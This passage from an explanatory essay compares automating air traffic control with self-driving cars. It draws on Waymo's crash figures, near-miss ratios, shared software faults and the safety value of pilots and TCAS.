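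This method assumes that engineers know how often each situation arises, that simulated pilots and aircraft behave like real ones, and that the list is complete. A situation missing from the list adds nothing to the calculated rate, however dangerous it is. Waymo's record suggests that completing the list may not be the main difficulty, since school buses and road works would have been on it. The simulation also has to include difficult versions of each situation, such as a school bus that the software wrongly concludes the car is blocking.

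Near misses offer another shortcut because they are more common than accidents. Suppose that one loss of separation in 10,000 ends in a fatal collision. The target of 5 accidents per billion flight hours then allows 50 losses of separation per million hours, and 60,000 hours without one would be enough to show that a system meets the target. A sector averaging 15 aircraft would log those hours in under six months. Near misses would also have given warning at Reagan National, where helicopters and airliners had been passing close to each other for years before the collision in 2025.

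The weak point is the ratio of near misses to accidents, which engineers have to borrow from human controllers. Waymo's figures show that such ratios can change when a machine takes over. Human drivers have about one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes, while Waymo's cars have had one for every 61. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have predicted about 10 serious ones, but there were 3.

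That mistake would have made the cars look worse than they are. With air traffic control, it could make the software look safer than it is. Controllers who lose separation usually notice and try to correct it, but a program that loses separation because its position data is wrong would not detect the loss. It might have fewer near misses than people do, yet a larger share of them could end in collisions. An independent check, such as TSAFE or TCAS, makes the borrowed ratio safer to use, provided it doesn't rely on the same faulty data.

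### Cars and aircraft compared

| | Self-driving cars | Air traffic control | Which is easier to automate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Usually possible within seconds | Impossible in flight; aircraft can circle or divert while fuel lasts | Cars |
| Reach of one fault | All cars with the same software, but most keep their own sensors and brakes | Every aircraft in a sector, or most of a country | Cars |
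| Time to react | Often a second or two | Usually minutes | Air traffic control |
| Other people | Pedestrians, cyclists and drivers who may break the rules | Trained pilots who file plans and repeat instructions | Air traffic control |
| Finding other traffic | The car's own cameras, radar and lasers | Radar, plus signals that most aircraft send | Air traffic control |
| Backup on the spot | Often nobody | Two pilots and TCAS in each airliner | Air traffic control |
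| Human standard to beat | All drivers, including drunk ones | Selected and trained controllers | Cars |

Self-driving cars can have much less time to react than software directing aircraft in cruising flight would. On 23 January 2026 a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica and was hit by a Waymo car, suffering minor injuries according to NHTSA. Two airliners on course to conflict are usually visible on radar for many minutes beforehand, so software has time to try again if its first attempt is slow or uncertain. Warning times on runways are closer to those on city streets, as the fire truck at LaGuardia showed.

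Pilots are an even bigger advantage. A Waymo car may carry nobody who could take the wheel, but an airliner under automated control would still have a crew who could refuse a bad instruction, avoid a storm or land on a river. Automating the controller therefore removes one of several people who can notice a mistake. But the crew may still follow a bad instruction, as at Überlingen, where the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller's instruction to descend instead of TCAS's instruction to climb.

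Aircraft cannot stop in the way cars can, but this is less of a problem because software can arrange aircraft to stay apart for a while without instructions. A car needs only an empty piece of road to stop, whereas an air traffic system must arrange this separation for every aircraft at once and have a fallback that can take over before any of them get too close.

A shared fault is harder to design around. On the night of 18 May, seven Waymo cars made the same mistake, but each could have hit a cone or a truck only on its own. If software separating aircraft misread a storm in the same way everywhere, it could send many flights into the same gap. Installing corrections gradually, as Waymo does, would help because one sector could run the new version while its neighbours kept the old one. But the August 2025 update also reached the fleet over several weeks, and Waymo recorded the first school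 bus incident only after the update was in wide use.

The human safety record may be the least favourable part of the comparison with self-driving cars for full automation of air traffic control. Human drivers would have been expected to have 58 serious crashes over the 271 million miles that Waymo's cars drove, which gave Waymo a record it could measurably improve on. Controllers lose separation from time to time, but collisions are so rare that it could take decades to show that software was safer, even if it were ten times safer. Savings in fuel or delay could be shown sooner, and near misses would give some evidence about safety.

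Waymo can also leave hard cases to others. When it withdrew from freeways, its passengers took slower streets or another taxi, and human drivers kept using the freeways. An automated control centre could hand control back to people during a storm only if it still employed enough controllers who practised regularly.
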